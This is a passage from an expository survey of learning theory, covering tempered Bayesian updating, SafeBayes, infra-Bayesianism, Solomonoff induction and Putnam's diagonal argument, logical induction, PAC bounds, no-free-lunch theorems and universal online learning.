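These checks are probably the most useful remedy available, but they come from outside the learner, because conditioning alone never leads it to doubt its whole list of hypotheses. A statistician, or a designer who builds the check in, must decide what to compare and what counts as a bad fit. Passing a check is weak evidence that an error is absent unless the check had a good chance of exposing it. No comparison with the tosses, for example, can reveal a mistake about the coin's denomination.

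### Updating more cautiously

Grünwald and van Ommen's own remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, before multiplying it by the prior. With η = 1 this is ordinary conditioning, and with η = 0 the learner ignores the data. For the learner that considers 0.4 and 0.7, a rate of one half would turn the odds of 800 to 1 into about 28 to 1. This would only slow its convergence on 0.4, which is still the closest hypothesis it has. In the curve-fitting problem, a learning rate of about 0.4 made the learner predict well.

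The right learning rate depends on the unknown truth, so the SafeBayes method estimates it from the data. It tries several rates, predicts each observation from the earlier ones, and keeps the rate with the smallest total error. Ordinary scoring uses the hypotheses' combined forecast, which can look good even when the individual hypotheses are bad, so one version of SafeBayes instead scores hypotheses drawn at random from the posterior. In the experiments, SafeBayes did far better than standard updating when the model was wrong and hardly worse when the model was right.

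Reducing η slightly can help even if the truth is on the list. In Barron's example, with η = 0.9, a successful step function gains a factor of only 2 to the power 0.9n, while the share of step functions that succeed is still about one in 2ⁿ. The step functions' combined weight therefore shrinks exponentially, and the smooth curves end up with most of the weight.

The supplementary material to *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* describes several limits of these methods. Tempered updating can't help when the prior gives too little weight near the truth, so it wouldn't fix the measurement-error learner. SafeBayes may choose a different rate if the same data arrive in a different order. When Grünwald and van Ommen wrote, the proof that SafeBayes finds a good rate required restrictive conditions, including a cap on how strongly any observation can favour one hypothesis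 over another. *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019) covers a wider family of regression models. It shows that for suitable rates the posterior concentrates around the best approximation to the truth among the learner's hypotheses, though not necessarily the truth itself. This holds even when the model gets the noise badly wrong, as long as extreme observations are rare enough.

### Hypotheses that leave questions open

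Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began developing infra-Bayesianism in 2020 for learners that can't list every possible world. It replaces the ordinary hypothesis, which gives a probability to every possible observation, with a set of such probability distributions, without specifying which one is correct. The learner judges a course of action by its expected result under the worst distribution in the set.

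Suppose a learner earns a point for each bit it guesses correctly. An opponent with a copy of the learner's program chooses each odd-numbered bit to make the learner's guess wrong, and each even-numbered bit repeats the one before it. The learner can't include an exact description of this world among its hypotheses. But it can include the hypothesis that even-numbered bits repeat the previous bit and odd-numbered bits may be anything, which is true of this world. A learner that acts on this hypothesis will guess at least half of the bits correctly, whatever the opponent does. An ordinary Bayesian could imitate it by treating the odd-numbered bits as fair coin tosses, but its model would then be misspecified, and theorems that assume a correctly specified model would no longer apply.

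In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy proved guarantees for a general version of this problem. Each hypothesis assigns a set of distributions to every decision, and an adversary who has seen the whole history may choose any distribution from that set. Regret measures how far the learner falls short of what it could have secured had it known the right set from the start. They worked out which collections of hypotheses let a learner's average regret shrink at a reasonable pace, but did not address how much computation this would take.

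The guarantee still requires one of the sets to contain the true world, but this is a much weaker requirement than listing that world exactly. The guarantee is also weaker, because the learner secures only a minimum payoff and may never find out what determines the odd-numbered bits. A designer can always make the requirement easier to meet by using larger sets, but larger sets have worse worst cases. If the learner considers only the set of all possible worlds, that set is certain to contain the true one, but the learner has no reason to prefer one guess to another.

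## Could one learner be guaranteed to learn every pattern?

A learner with an exact list of hypotheses can fail when the truth isn't on it, so an obvious remedy is to make the list as long as possible. In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a list that covers every pattern a computer program could produce. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, quotes a standard textbook's claim that this approach "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction. Sterkenburg thinks it does not, because of an argument the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963.

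### A mixture of every computable source

Suppose again that a learner watches an endless stream of bits. The source of the stream is whatever generates it, and a source is computable if some program could calculate, to any desired accuracy, the chance of each next bit given the bits so far. A coin with a bias of 0.7 is a computable source. So is a machine that prints the binary digits of π, where the correct next digit always has a chance of 1.

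Every program is a finite text, so a single list can contain all the computable sources. Give the source μᵢ a positive weight w(i), with the weights adding up to 1, and let the learner's probability for a record x be

M(x) = w(1)μ₁(x) + w(2)μ₂(x) + w(3)μ₃(x) + …

This is an ordinary Bayesian prior with countably many hypotheses. If source μᵢ generates the data, M's forecasts converge to the true chances with probability 1 under μᵢ. This follows from the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, which applies because M gives every event at least w(i) times the probability that μᵢ gives it, making μᵢ absolutely continuous with respect to M. Doob's theorem allows a learner to fail on a set of hypotheses with prior probability zero, but here every hypothesis has positive prior probability, so the learner succeeds on all of them.

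The mixture also has a guarantee that assumes nothing about the source. It uses the log loss, which charges a forecaster −log₂ p when the bit that occurs had probability p. A forecast of 1 costs nothing, one half costs 1 bit and one quarter costs 2 bits. Adding these charges over a record gives −log₂ of the probability the forecaster gave to the whole record. Since M(x) is at least w(i)μᵢ(x),

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ μᵢ(x) − log₂ w(i).

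The mixture's total regret against predictor i is therefore at most −log₂ w(i) on any stream of any length. For a predictor with a weight of 1/1024, the limit is 10 bits. If that predictor gives each correct digit of π a probability of 1, it loses nothing on them, so the mixture loses at most 10 bits in total. The mixture loses at least 1 bit each time it gives the correct digit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most ten times.

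### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam criticized Carnap's attempt to define, once and for all, how strongly any body of evidence supports any prediction. He took this to be a design for a "cleverest possible" learning machine, and he argued that no such machine can exist. It would have to be computable and also learn every computable pattern, which no predictor can do.

The proof applies the trick behind Oakes's contrary weather to any computable predictor. Before each bit, we run the predictor on the record so far, then make the next bit a 1 if the predictor gives 1 a probability of one half or less, and a 0 otherwise. For the coin learner with a uniform prior, whose probability for the next 1 is (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h ones in n bits, the construction begins as follows.

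| Bits so far | Learner's probability of 1 | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 |

The stream is 101010…, a simple pattern. The learner never gives the correct bit a probability above one half, so it loses at least 1 bit at every step, while a predictor that alternates between 1 and 0 loses nothing.

The predictor's contrary stream is computable because the predictor is, and the instructions for producing the stream are a program. A more sophisticated predictor has a more complicated contrary stream, but that stream is still computable. Solomonoff's mixture converges on every computable stream, so no program can calculate the mixture. The list of sources exists, but no program can generate it, because some programs run forever without producing an answer and there is no general way to exclude them.

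Carnap replied that a learner needn't detect every computable pattern. Putnam had mentioned the hypothesis that the objects in prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap thought no physicist would take such a law seriously. He wanted to consider only laws that make the next observation depend on a fixed number of the observations just before it. The restriction is reasonable, but a learner restricted this way isn't guaranteed to learn every pattern.

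Putnam believed that scientists escape his argument because they keep the first proposed hypothesis that fits the data, and so will eventually accept any true computable hypothesis that somebody proposes. Sterkenburg (2019), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, answers that Putnam is comparing a specific method with a general scheme. Once we specify a computable rule for proposing hypotheses, there is also a data stream whose pattern the scientists' method fails to learn. If we leave the proposals open, a Bayesian can leave them open too. This seems right, so the argument isn't a problem only for people who use probabilities.

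### Why weaker standards of computability don't help

Solomonoff had another version of his idea, which the Russian mathematician Leonid Levin made rigorous around 1970. Its list includes the faulty programs. A program that reads an endless series of fair coin tosses may print bits forever, or it may stop printing for good. If it prints 001 with probability 0.10, it might continue to 0010 with probability 0.05, continue to 0011 with probability 0.03, and get stuck at 001 with the remaining 0.02. Probabilities like these, where the continuations of a string can add up to less than the string itself, are called a semimeasure.

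A computer can list all programs if it doesn't have to remove the faulty ones. It can also approximate from below the probability a program gives to any record. It tries more and more inputs, running the program longer each time, and adds to its total whenever it finds another input that makes the program print that record. The total rises towards the right value, though nobody can tell how close it is. Mathematicians call such a quantity semicomputable. A mixture of all semicomputable semimeasures is itself semicomputable, so this class, unlike the class of computable sources, contains a mixture of all its own members, and Putnam's construction seems no longer to apply.

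But a forecast is the probability of the record followed by a 1, divided by the probability of the record. This ratio can rise or fall during a longer search, even though the computer's totals for the two probabilities never decrease. Suppose the current totals are 0.02 and 0.03, which gives a provisional forecast of two thirds. After a longer search the totals might be 0.02 and 0.08, which gives one quarter.

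Sterkenburg uses another diagonal argument to prove that the mixture's forecasts are not semicomputable. If they were, a computer could approach them from below. It could then search a run of 1s for a point where its lower bound on the probability of another 1 exceeds one half. It would always find one, because a stream that ends in endless 1s is computable and the mixture would converge on it. The computer could then put a 0 at that point, start a new run of 1s, and repeat the process. The resulting stream would be computable, but the mixture would infinitely often give the correct bit a probability below one half, which contradicts its convergence on all computable streams.

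The only remaining guarantee is that a computer's estimates of each forecast eventually settle on the right value, and they need not improve along the way. Sterkenburg shows that weakening the computability requirement again doesn't help, because a version of the diagonal argument works at every further level. Without any computability requirement, he sees no reason to prefer semimeasures to the simpler mixture of computable sources.

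### Is it a strong assumption that the world is computable?

The convergence guarantee still requires the source to be computable. Defenders consider this a very mild condition. Even Neth (2022), a critic, calls it a minimal assumption in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* and describes the mixture as a "universal pattern detector". The case for this view is strong, because scientists rely on a computable hypothesis whenever they use a theory to calculate what will happen, and the list contains every such hypothesis, including those nobody has thought of yet.

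The condition excludes some ordinary-looking sources. Most numbers between 0 and 1 are not computable, so neither are most possible biases of a coin. But the failure in such cases is slight. The uniform coin learner learns every bias, and because it is computable, it is part of the mixture. By a theorem of Ehud Lehrer and Rann Smorodinsky, which Belot cites in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, the mixture's forecasts for such a coin also become as accurate as we like, except perhaps on a set of tosses whose share of the total shrinks to zero.

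The regret guarantee gives defenders a second argument, similar to Hans Reichenbach's claim that induction will succeed if any method can. Nature may not be computable, but the methods people and machines can use presumably are, and the mixture does almost as well as any of them on every stream. Sterkenburg finds this argument more promising than a claim about nature, which he thinks is hard to evaluate. The defenders seem right that the theorem requires little of the world, but it requires the learner to use the mixture, which no person or machine can do.

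### Which machine measures simplicity?

The guarantees hold for any positive weights, but the weights determine how soon the guarantees become useful. Solomonoff wanted to favour simple hypotheses, and the usual version gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). A program's length depends on the language it is written in or, technically, on the choice of universal machine (a machine that can run any program).

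Neth considers a stream that starts with ten zeros. Suppose that in one language the shortest program for endless zeros is 20 bits long, and the shortest for ten zeros followed by endless ones is 35. Comparing just these two programs, the learner favours another zero by 2¹⁵ to one, or about 33,000 to one. In a language with the lengths reversed, the same rule and data favour a one by the same odds. Unless we have a reason to prefer one language, the theory doesn't justify expecting another zero.

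The standard reply is that the difference disappears as data accumulate. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so each Solomonoff prior gives every event at least some fixed fraction of the probability that another gives it. The priors are therefore absolutely continuous with respect to each other, and each assigns probability 1 to their merging. Sterkenburg cautions that there are streams on which two such learners never come to agree, and that for a given finite record, a suitable choice of machines can make their probabilities differ by any factor.

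He also doubts that the theory supports Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. The same priors can arise from formulas that don't mention program length, and the proof of convergence uses only the fact that every hypothesis has some weight. He seems clearly right about this, since a learner that gave long programs more weight than many short ones would have the same guarantee, with different constants.

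### Approximations lose the guarantee

Nobody can run Solomonoff's mixture, so its defenders suggest approximating it, for instance by stopping each program after a fixed number of steps. Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that his theory could still serve as "a kind of 'gold standard'" for induction.

Neth argues that this reply undermines the reply about convergence. Any approximation we can use is computable, so by Putnam's argument it gives probability zero to some computable stream. Two approximations may exclude different streams, in which case they are not absolutely continuous with respect to each other and are not guaranteed to merge.

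The uniform coin learner can disagree permanently with a learner that puts half its prior on the stream 101010… and half on the uniform coin prior. If the bits do alternate, the second learner is soon almost certain of each next bit, while the first learner's predictions stay close to one half forever. By Nielsen and Stewart's result, the second learner initially assigns probability one half to the two polarizing. Sterkenburg points out that every computable predictor, including these two, approximates Solomonoff's mixture for some choice of universal machine and some limit on the search.

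Requiring acceptable approximations to agree about what has probability zero would make all of them exclude the same computable streams, which is the kind of substantive assumption the theory was supposed to avoid. Treating the approximation as only a tool for estimating one's real, uncomputable probabilities assumes that one has such probabilities. Neth doubts that a person or a machine could have them, since any physical system can presumably represent and act on only a computable prior.

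Sterkenburg thinks the advice to approximate the ideal amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible, and asks, "did we need all this math for that?" He applies the point to research on deep learning. In a 2025 study, Chris Mingard and colleagues found that randomly chosen settings of a neural network tend to produce simple functions, as measured by a common compression algorithm. They compared this with the preference for short programs in Solomonoff's universal predictor. Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may help explain why such networks generalize well. But a bias toward simple functions is still one particular inductive bias, which suits some data and not others, and comparing it with a universal predictor doesn't change that.

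### Every method fails on most streams

Belot asks how much any single method can learn, computable or not. If success means that every guess is right from some point on, a learner succeeds on only countably many streams. After its last mistake, the stream always matches the learner's guesses, so the finite record up to that mistake determines the rest. There are only countably many finite records but uncountably many streams, so the learner fails on nearly all of them.

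If the learner only needs its share of wrong guesses to shrink to zero, it succeeds on uncountably many streams, but those streams still form a meagre set. A learner that forecasts chances also succeeds on only a meagre set of sources.

No method dominates the rest, either. For any guessing method, there is another that always makes the opposite guess, and the two never succeed on the same stream. Any method can also be improved. To make it succeed on a stream where it fails, one can combine it with a method that predicts that stream and switch between the two after every mistake. If either method would eventually stop making mistakes, so will the combination. But the improved method still fails on nearly all streams, and it can always be improved again. This result is stronger than the no-free-lunch theorems for classification, many of which depend on averaging over possible situations.

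The comparison between countable and uncountable sets is less damaging than it sounds, because most streams have no pattern that a finite description could capture, and failing to guess fair coin tosses is hardly a fault in a learner. Belot's result about computable learners and computable streams is a stronger challenge, because all of those streams have patterns. In the game of adding blocks, the second player can follow a program that keeps the finished stream out of the learner's success set. In this sense, each learner's successes are rare even among computable streams. Belot concludes that choosing a method means making "a bet about what the world is like". As before, the sizes of these sets don't measure how likely the bet is to succeed.

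### What a computable Bayesian gives up

Putnam's argument assumes that the learner always produces a forecast. Without this assumption, a single program's error rate can shrink to zero on every computable stream, as Belot (2024) describes in *Mechanical Turkeys*. The Latvian computer scientist Karlis Podnieks found such a program in 1975. After n bits, it runs the first log₂ n programs in a standard list and waits for one that reproduces the whole record and prints a further bit, which it uses as its guess. Each wrong guess permanently eliminates the program that produced it, so Podnieks's program makes only about 20 wrong guesses in the first million bits.

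Someone trying to build a contrary stream has to wait for each guess before doing the opposite, and at some point this learner will compute forever without guessing. On a computable stream, it fails to answer at most finitely many times. But if the stream's program is number 100 on the list, the learner is certain to answer only after 2¹⁰⁰ bits. So a learner can be guaranteed, in a weak sense, to learn every computable pattern, but this one is useless in practice.

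Belot shows that a computable Bayesian can imitate any such learner. For each record, the Bayesian starts with a probability of one half and runs the other learner's program. If the program produces a guess after one step, the probability of the guessed bit becomes 0.51. If it takes two steps, the probability becomes 0.501, and each further step adds another zero before the 1. The Bayesian leans towards the right bit whenever the other learner guesses correctly, but it may never be more than minimally confident.

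An example shows that this isn't just a defect of the construction. A stream is self-describing if it begins with some number k of zeros followed by a 1, and program number k prints the whole stream. A simple learner can learn all of these streams with one mistake each. It guesses 0 until the first 1 appears, then counts the zeros and runs the program with that number to predict the rest. Any computable stream can be made self-describing by changing finitely many bits, so self-describing streams can be as complicated as we like.

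A computable Bayesian can also come to favour the correct next bit on every self-describing stream. But Belot proves that for any margin around one half, however narrow, its forecasts will fall within that margin infinitely often on some self-describing stream. To succeed on every such stream, it must also give a positive probability to the stream being uncomputable, even if it knows that the stream is computable. If its prior rules out uncomputable streams, there are self-describing streams it will never learn.

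This choice is awkward for a Bayesian, because to learn as much as possible it must doubt something it knows. Belot suspects that a computable Bayesian that is certain the stream is computable could not even match Podnieks's vanishing error rate on all computable streams, but he leaves the question open.

### A computable learner that reasons about logic

Ordinary Bayesian theory has a further computational problem, because it requires a coherent learner to be certain of every logical truth from the start, including the answers to calculations it hasn't done. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a computable learner without this requirement. The learner assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises those probabilities every day, while a separate deductive process, such as a program that searches for proofs, gradually establishes which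 statements are true.

They treat the learner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true, and traders can buy and sell shares at those prices. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of the work, defines a logical inductor as a learner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if a program can compute its strategy in polynomial time, meaning the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days so far. A trader exploits the learner if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded.

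A learner might price a series of statements such as "the millionth decimal digit of π is 7", for later and later digits. If it kept pricing them at 0.2 and about a tenth turned out true, a trader could grow rich at limited risk by selling shares in all of them. So a learner that no trader can exploit must eventually price them near 0.1, before anyone has calculated the digits.

To build such a learner, Garrabrant and colleagues show that for any one trader there are prices at which it does not trade. They then combine all the traders into a single "supertrader", which takes more of them into account each day, and set prices at which it does not trade. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the work was done, calls the resulting algorithm computable but inefficient.

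Many properties follow from the fact that no trader can exploit the learner. It often recognizes patterns of true and false statements long before the deductive process can prove them. It also comes to have accurate beliefs about its current probabilities and to trust its later ones. Roughly, on the supposition that it will later give a statement a probability above 0.9, it already gives that statement a probability of about 0.9 or more. Lévy's theorem uses a similar property of Bayesians, who expect their future probabilities to equal their present ones on average. The logical inductor acquires this trust in the limit, because a trader could profit from mistrust.

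This guarantee doesn't need the qualifier "almost surely" because it involves no probability measure. But it depends on the deductive process, which determines what counts as true, and on the efficient traders, which determine which patterns the learner must find. It also gives no useful limit on how long the learner will take to find them.

Putnam's argument shows why the limit on traders matters. Suppose that for each day there is a statement that is true exactly when the learner's price for it that day is below one half. Calculating the learner's price settles the statement, but this takes more time than any efficient trader has. The learner's prices for these statements approach one half, so on the day it does no better than a coin toss. It finds out whether each statement was true only later, when the deductive process has proved or disproved it.

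## What do machine-learning guarantees assume instead?

Many theorems in machine learning concern learners that have no prior and so assign no probability to their own success. These theorems instead make assumptions about how the data reach the learner and which rules the designer lets it choose from.

### Probably approximately correct

Suppose a learner must sort mushrooms into edible and poisonous. It has a list of a million candidate rules, such as "poisonous if the gills are white", and a sample of labelled mushrooms. Every mushroom, in the sample or met later, comes independently from the same distribution, so the data are i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed"). Suppose also that the problem is realizable, which here means some rule on the list is never wrong. The learner picks any rule that fits the whole sample.

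A rule's error rate is its chance of misclassifying the next mushroom. We can calculate how many examples give the learner a 99 percent chance of picking a rule with an error rate of at most 1 percent.

1. Call a rule bad if its error rate is above ε, here 0.01.
2. A bad rule fits one random mushroom with a chance of less than 1 − ε. It fits m independent ones with a chance of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
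3. If the list has |H| rules, the chance that any bad rule fits the whole sample is at most |H|e^(−εm).
4. To bring this down to δ, the chance of failure we accept, it is enough that m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

With a million rules and ε = δ = 0.01, this gives 1,843 examples. A list a thousand times as long would need only about 690 more. Leslie Valiant introduced such guarantees in 1984. They are called PAC guarantees because the chosen rule is probably (with a chance of at least 1 − δ) approximately (to within ε) correct.

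The same sample size is enough for every distribution of mushrooms, so this convergence is uniform, which no method could achieve for the ravens. PAC learning achieves it by assuming random sampling and settling for a weaker guarantee. If more than one raven in a hundred is nonblack, the chance that 461 randomly sampled ravens are all black is below 1 percent. So 461 black ravens are good evidence that nearly all ravens are black, but they can't show that all are.

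The 99 percent describes the procedure before the sample is drawn. As *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* points out, it strictly implies nothing about the particular rule the learner ends up with. Calculating the probability that this rule is good requires a prior.

### When no rule is perfect

The agnostic version of PAC learning does not assume realizability. The learner picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample, which is called empirical risk minimization. By Wassily Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a given rule's error rate on the sample differs from its true error rate by more than ε/2 is at most 2e^(−mε²/2). Adding these chances over the whole list, as before, shows that 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε² examples are enough to bring every rule's sample error rate within ε/2 of its true error rate, with probability at least 1 − δ. The chosen rule's true error rate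 is then at most ε above the lowest on the list. With the same numbers as before, this takes about 382,000 examples.

This guarantees success only relative to the rules on the list, so if the best one is wrong 40 percent of the time, the learner's rule may be wrong 41 percent of the time. But a misspecified Bayesian may not have even that guarantee. The coin learner that ruled out "never heads" after a single head settled on the worse of its two forecasters, whereas comparing their squared errors would have picked the better one.

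Some infinite sets of rules are learnable too. By the central theorem of the field, a set of rules is learnable in the agnostic sense exactly when its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is finite. This dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way, and a higher dimension requires more examples. Threshold rules, for example, label a mushroom poisonous if its cap is at least a certain width. They can label one mushroom either way, but they can't label a narrow cap poisonous and a wider one edible, so their VC dimension is 1. A set of rules can have infinite VC dimension even with only one adjustable parameter, as does a family of wave-shaped rules in which only the frequency varies.

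So the designer has to choose a limited set of rules. A larger set is more likely to contain a good rule, but the learner needs more data to find it.

### No free lunch

Without such a limit, the guarantee fails. Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, gives a computer-checked version of a theorem from a textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David. The theorem covers any learner that learns to sort inputs into two classes from a sample smaller than half the number of possible inputs. For each such learner and sample size, there is a distribution on which some rule is never wrong, but the learner has at least a 1/7 chance of choosing a rule with an error rate of at least 1/8.

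To see why, suppose there are 2m equally common kinds of mushroom, and each kind is labelled by a coin toss. A sample of m mushrooms leaves at least half the kinds unseen, and any learner will on average be wrong about half of those. Its average error rate over all labellings is therefore at least 1/4, so on some labelling its average across samples is at least 1/4. On that labelling, the learner must have at least a 1/7 chance of an error rate of 1/8 or more, because a smaller chance would put its average below 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 1/8 = 1/4.

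This doesn't contradict the PAC bound, because there are 2^(2m) ways to label 2m kinds of mushroom, and the PAC formula requires more than m examples for a list that long.

In his no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s, David Wolpert made a stronger claim, about averages. Suppose someone guesses each morning whether breakfast will be tasty, using only the record of earlier mornings. Over three mornings there are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods. Every method makes no mistakes in one of the eight histories, one mistake in three of them, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one. If all histories count equally, every method is wrong half the time on average. Wolpert proved a similar result for classifying inputs outside the sample, and concluded that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". On this view, cross-validation, which tests candidate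 methods on fresh data and keeps the best, has no more justification than "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the worst.

The weak point is the equal weighting of all histories, which treats each morning as a fair coin toss that can't be predicted from past mornings. Critics replied in 1995 that Wolpert's average describes a universe in which learning is impossible. Wolpert answered that other weightings could just as easily favour a bad method, so anyone who uses a method has to show that the real weighting favours it.

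In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald reject this. They say that Wolpert has only moved the equal weighting from histories to weightings of histories. They also see no reason to think that objective chances determine which learning problems arise, let alone that those chances are equal. They seem right that Wolpert, if anyone, has to justify a weighting here. The criticism doesn't apply to the textbook theorem, because it uses coin tosses only to prove that a bad case exists and doesn't suggest that such cases are common.

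### Justified relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard methods need a model as well as data. For empirical risk minimization, the model is the list of rules. The method has no output until someone supplies that list, so we can only ask how well it does with a given list, not whether it suits the world by itself.

Here the mathematics clearly separates good methods from bad ones. If a learner chooses from a list of |H| rules using m examples, the rule with the fewest mistakes on those examples has an expected error rate within √(ln|H|/(2m)) of the best rule's. For a million rules and 10,000 examples, that is 2.6 percentage points. A learner that picks the rule with the most mistakes gets within the same margin of the worst rule's error rate. Cross-validation and its opposite, which picks the rule that does worst on held-out data, differ in the same way.

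One objection is that empirical risk minimization has its own bias, whatever list of hypotheses it is given, because it assumes that past mistakes are a guide to future ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the problem already includes this assumption, since the data are i.i.d. Another objection is that the method can be hard to separate from the model, and they grant this for deep neural networks.

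The most serious objection is that the list of rules itself needs a justification. If it comes from earlier experience, that inference also relied on assumptions, which need justifying in turn, and so on without end. They concede this, but say it is the old problem of induction and not a special defect of machine learning. They also draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober's criticism of David Hume, who held that all induction rests on the principle that nature is uniform. Sober thought Hume had confused this with the claim that every induction needs some assumption, which doesn't imply that they all need the same one. A botanist, for example, can defend a list of rules by talking about gills and spores, without having to defend the uniformity of nature.

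This answer refutes the claim that all methods are equally good, but it helps only people who already agree on a list. Two designers with different lists can each have a justified learner, and the learners may still disagree about the same mushroom.

### Any rule at all, eventually

In the no-free-lunch theorem, the sample size is fixed first, and the bad distribution depends on it. If we fix the distribution first and then let the sample grow, a single method can succeed on every distribution. The k-nearest-neighbour method classifies a new mushroom by a majority vote of the k most similar examples. Devroye, Gyorfi and colleagues (1994), in *On the Strong Universal Consistency of Nearest Neighbor Regression Function Estimates*, credit Charles Stone with discovering in 1977 that such methods can be universally consistent. This means that, with i.i.d. data, their error rate tends to the lowest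 any rule could achieve, whatever the distribution.

It is enough for k to grow without limit while k/n, the fraction of the n examples that vote, shrinks to zero. For instance, k can be the square root of n, which gives 100 votes from 10,000 examples and 1,000 from a million. More votes average out the noise in the labels, and the shrinking fraction keeps the voting examples similar to the new case. Spiegelman and Sacks (1980) proved the same in *Consistent Window Estimation in Nonparametric Regression* for methods that average over all examples within a certain distance. They also worked out how fast such methods converge, but only under further restrictions.

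We can't know how fast a method will converge without restricting the possible distributions. Devroye (1982) proved this in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*. Choose any sequence of margins that shrinks to zero, however slowly, such as one that is still 10 percentage points after ten billion examples and 1 point after 10¹⁰⁰. For any method, there is a distribution on which its error rate exceeds the lowest possible by more than the margin at infinitely many sample sizes. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) point out that a single distribution does this, whereas in bounds like the no-free-lunch theorem the bad distribution can change with the sample size.

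So Stone's theorem doesn't assume that the right rule is on a list, but as a result it gives no indication of when the method will succeed. The designer's choices still matter, because judging similarity mainly by colour rather than by size can make a very large difference to how well the method does on the first 10,000 mushrooms, even though it makes none in the limit.

### Keeping up with the best expert

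Regret bounds also drop the i.i.d. assumption. Suppose that each day a learner hears a yes-or-no prediction from each of a million experts, makes its own guess, and then finds out the answer. It starts with equal weights on all the experts. Each day it follows an expert picked at random in proportion to the weights, then takes about 10 percent off the weight of every expert who was wrong. Over 10,000 days, its expected number of mistakes is at most 263 more than the best expert's, whatever the answers are. For N experts and T days, with a well-chosen cut, this expected excess, called the expected regret, is at most √(T ln N/2).

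That is 2.6 mistakes per hundred days, the same margin as empirical risk minimization had with a million rules and 10,000 i.i.d. examples. So a learner doesn't need i.i.d. data to do nearly as well as the best rule. The assumption matters when someone wants to rely on the winning rule afterwards. With i.i.d. data, a rule that did well on a large sample will probably keep doing well. A regret bound only compares the learner's record with the experts' records over the same period, so it gives no reason to expect the best expert so far to do well tomorrow.

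The bound does require that whoever chooses the answers not see the learner's random pick first, though they may know its method and weights. If they saw the pick, they could make every guess wrong, like the contrary weather in Oakes's example. If one expert always says "yes" and another always says "no", one of them is right at least half the time, so the learner's regret would be at least half the number of days.

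The number of experts must also be limited in some way. Suppose there is one expert for every threshold rule on cap width. An opponent can always show the learner a mushroom whose width lies between the widest cap labelled edible so far and the narrowest labelled poisonous, and label it by tossing a coin. Some threshold fits all the labels at every stage, yet the learner is wrong half the time on average. Threshold rules would be easy to learn from i.i.d. data, since their VC dimension is 1.

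### Assuming only that learning is possible

In *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, Hanneke (2017) objects that theorists assume i.i.d. data mainly for convenience. He asks what a learner can do assuming only that the task is achievable.

In his framework, the inputs may come from any random process, and a fixed but unknown function determines the correct label of each. A learner is universally consistent for a process if its average error tends to zero whatever that function is. For some processes, no learner is universally consistent. For example, if the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the labels can be anything, earlier labels give no information about later ones. A learner is optimistically universal if it is universally consistent for every process where that is possible.

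Whether such a learner exists depends on how much it gets to see:

- An inductive learner sees some labelled examples and then has to stick to one rule. Hanneke proved that no inductive learner is optimistically universal when, for instance, the inputs are real numbers.
- A self-adaptive learner also gets no more labels after the initial examples, but it can revise its rule as it sees new inputs. Hanneke constructed an optimistically universal learner of this kind.
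- An online learner finds out the correct label after each guess. Hanneke left this case open and later offered a $5,000 reward for the answer.

Online learners can handle more processes than the others. Suppose the input is 1 once, then 2 twice, then 3 four times, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. An online learner that memorizes labels makes at most one mistake per number, so at most about 20 in the first million rounds. A learner that has stopped receiving labels soon receives only numbers whose labels it has never seen.

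*Universal Online Learning* (Blanchard, 2022) settled the online case with a small change to the nearest-neighbour method. The learner copies the label of the most similar stored example, but deletes any example that it has used twice. The ordinary method isn't optimistically universal, because on some processes a few bad examples lead to repeated mistakes. The paper also showed that a process is learnable online exactly when, for every division of the inputs into countably many regions, the number of regions visited in the first T rounds grows more slowly than T. The result assumes noise-free labels and a limit on the loss from any one mistake.

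Hanneke and Wang (2025), in *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes*, found that some prior knowledge of the labelling function may or may not make learning easier. If the learner knows that the function is a threshold, then every process is learnable by a learner designed for that process. For example, thresholds can label a million inputs in at most 1,000,001 ways. A learner that knows the first million inputs in advance can always guess with the majority of the labellings that still fit. Each mistake then rules out at least half of those labellings, so the learner makes fewer than 20 mistakes on these inputs. But no single learner succeeds on every process, because the opponent with the coin can defeat any particular learner.

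There is an optimistically universal learner for all functions but none for thresholds. This is possible because restricting the functions makes more processes learnable, so the learner has to succeed on more of them. For two-way classification, Hanneke and Wang worked out which sets of functions have such a learner. They also showed that the answer stays the same if the labels can be anything and the learner aims only for low regret.

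### Reichenbach's defence of induction

Hans Reichenbach defended induction in a similar way in the 1930s. Suppose we want to know the long-run share of heads in a series of tosses. Reichenbach recommended always using the share so far as the estimate. If the share tends to a limit, these estimates will converge to it. If it doesn't, there is no long-run share to find, so every other method fails too. We therefore have nothing to lose by using induction, even if we can't show that it will work.

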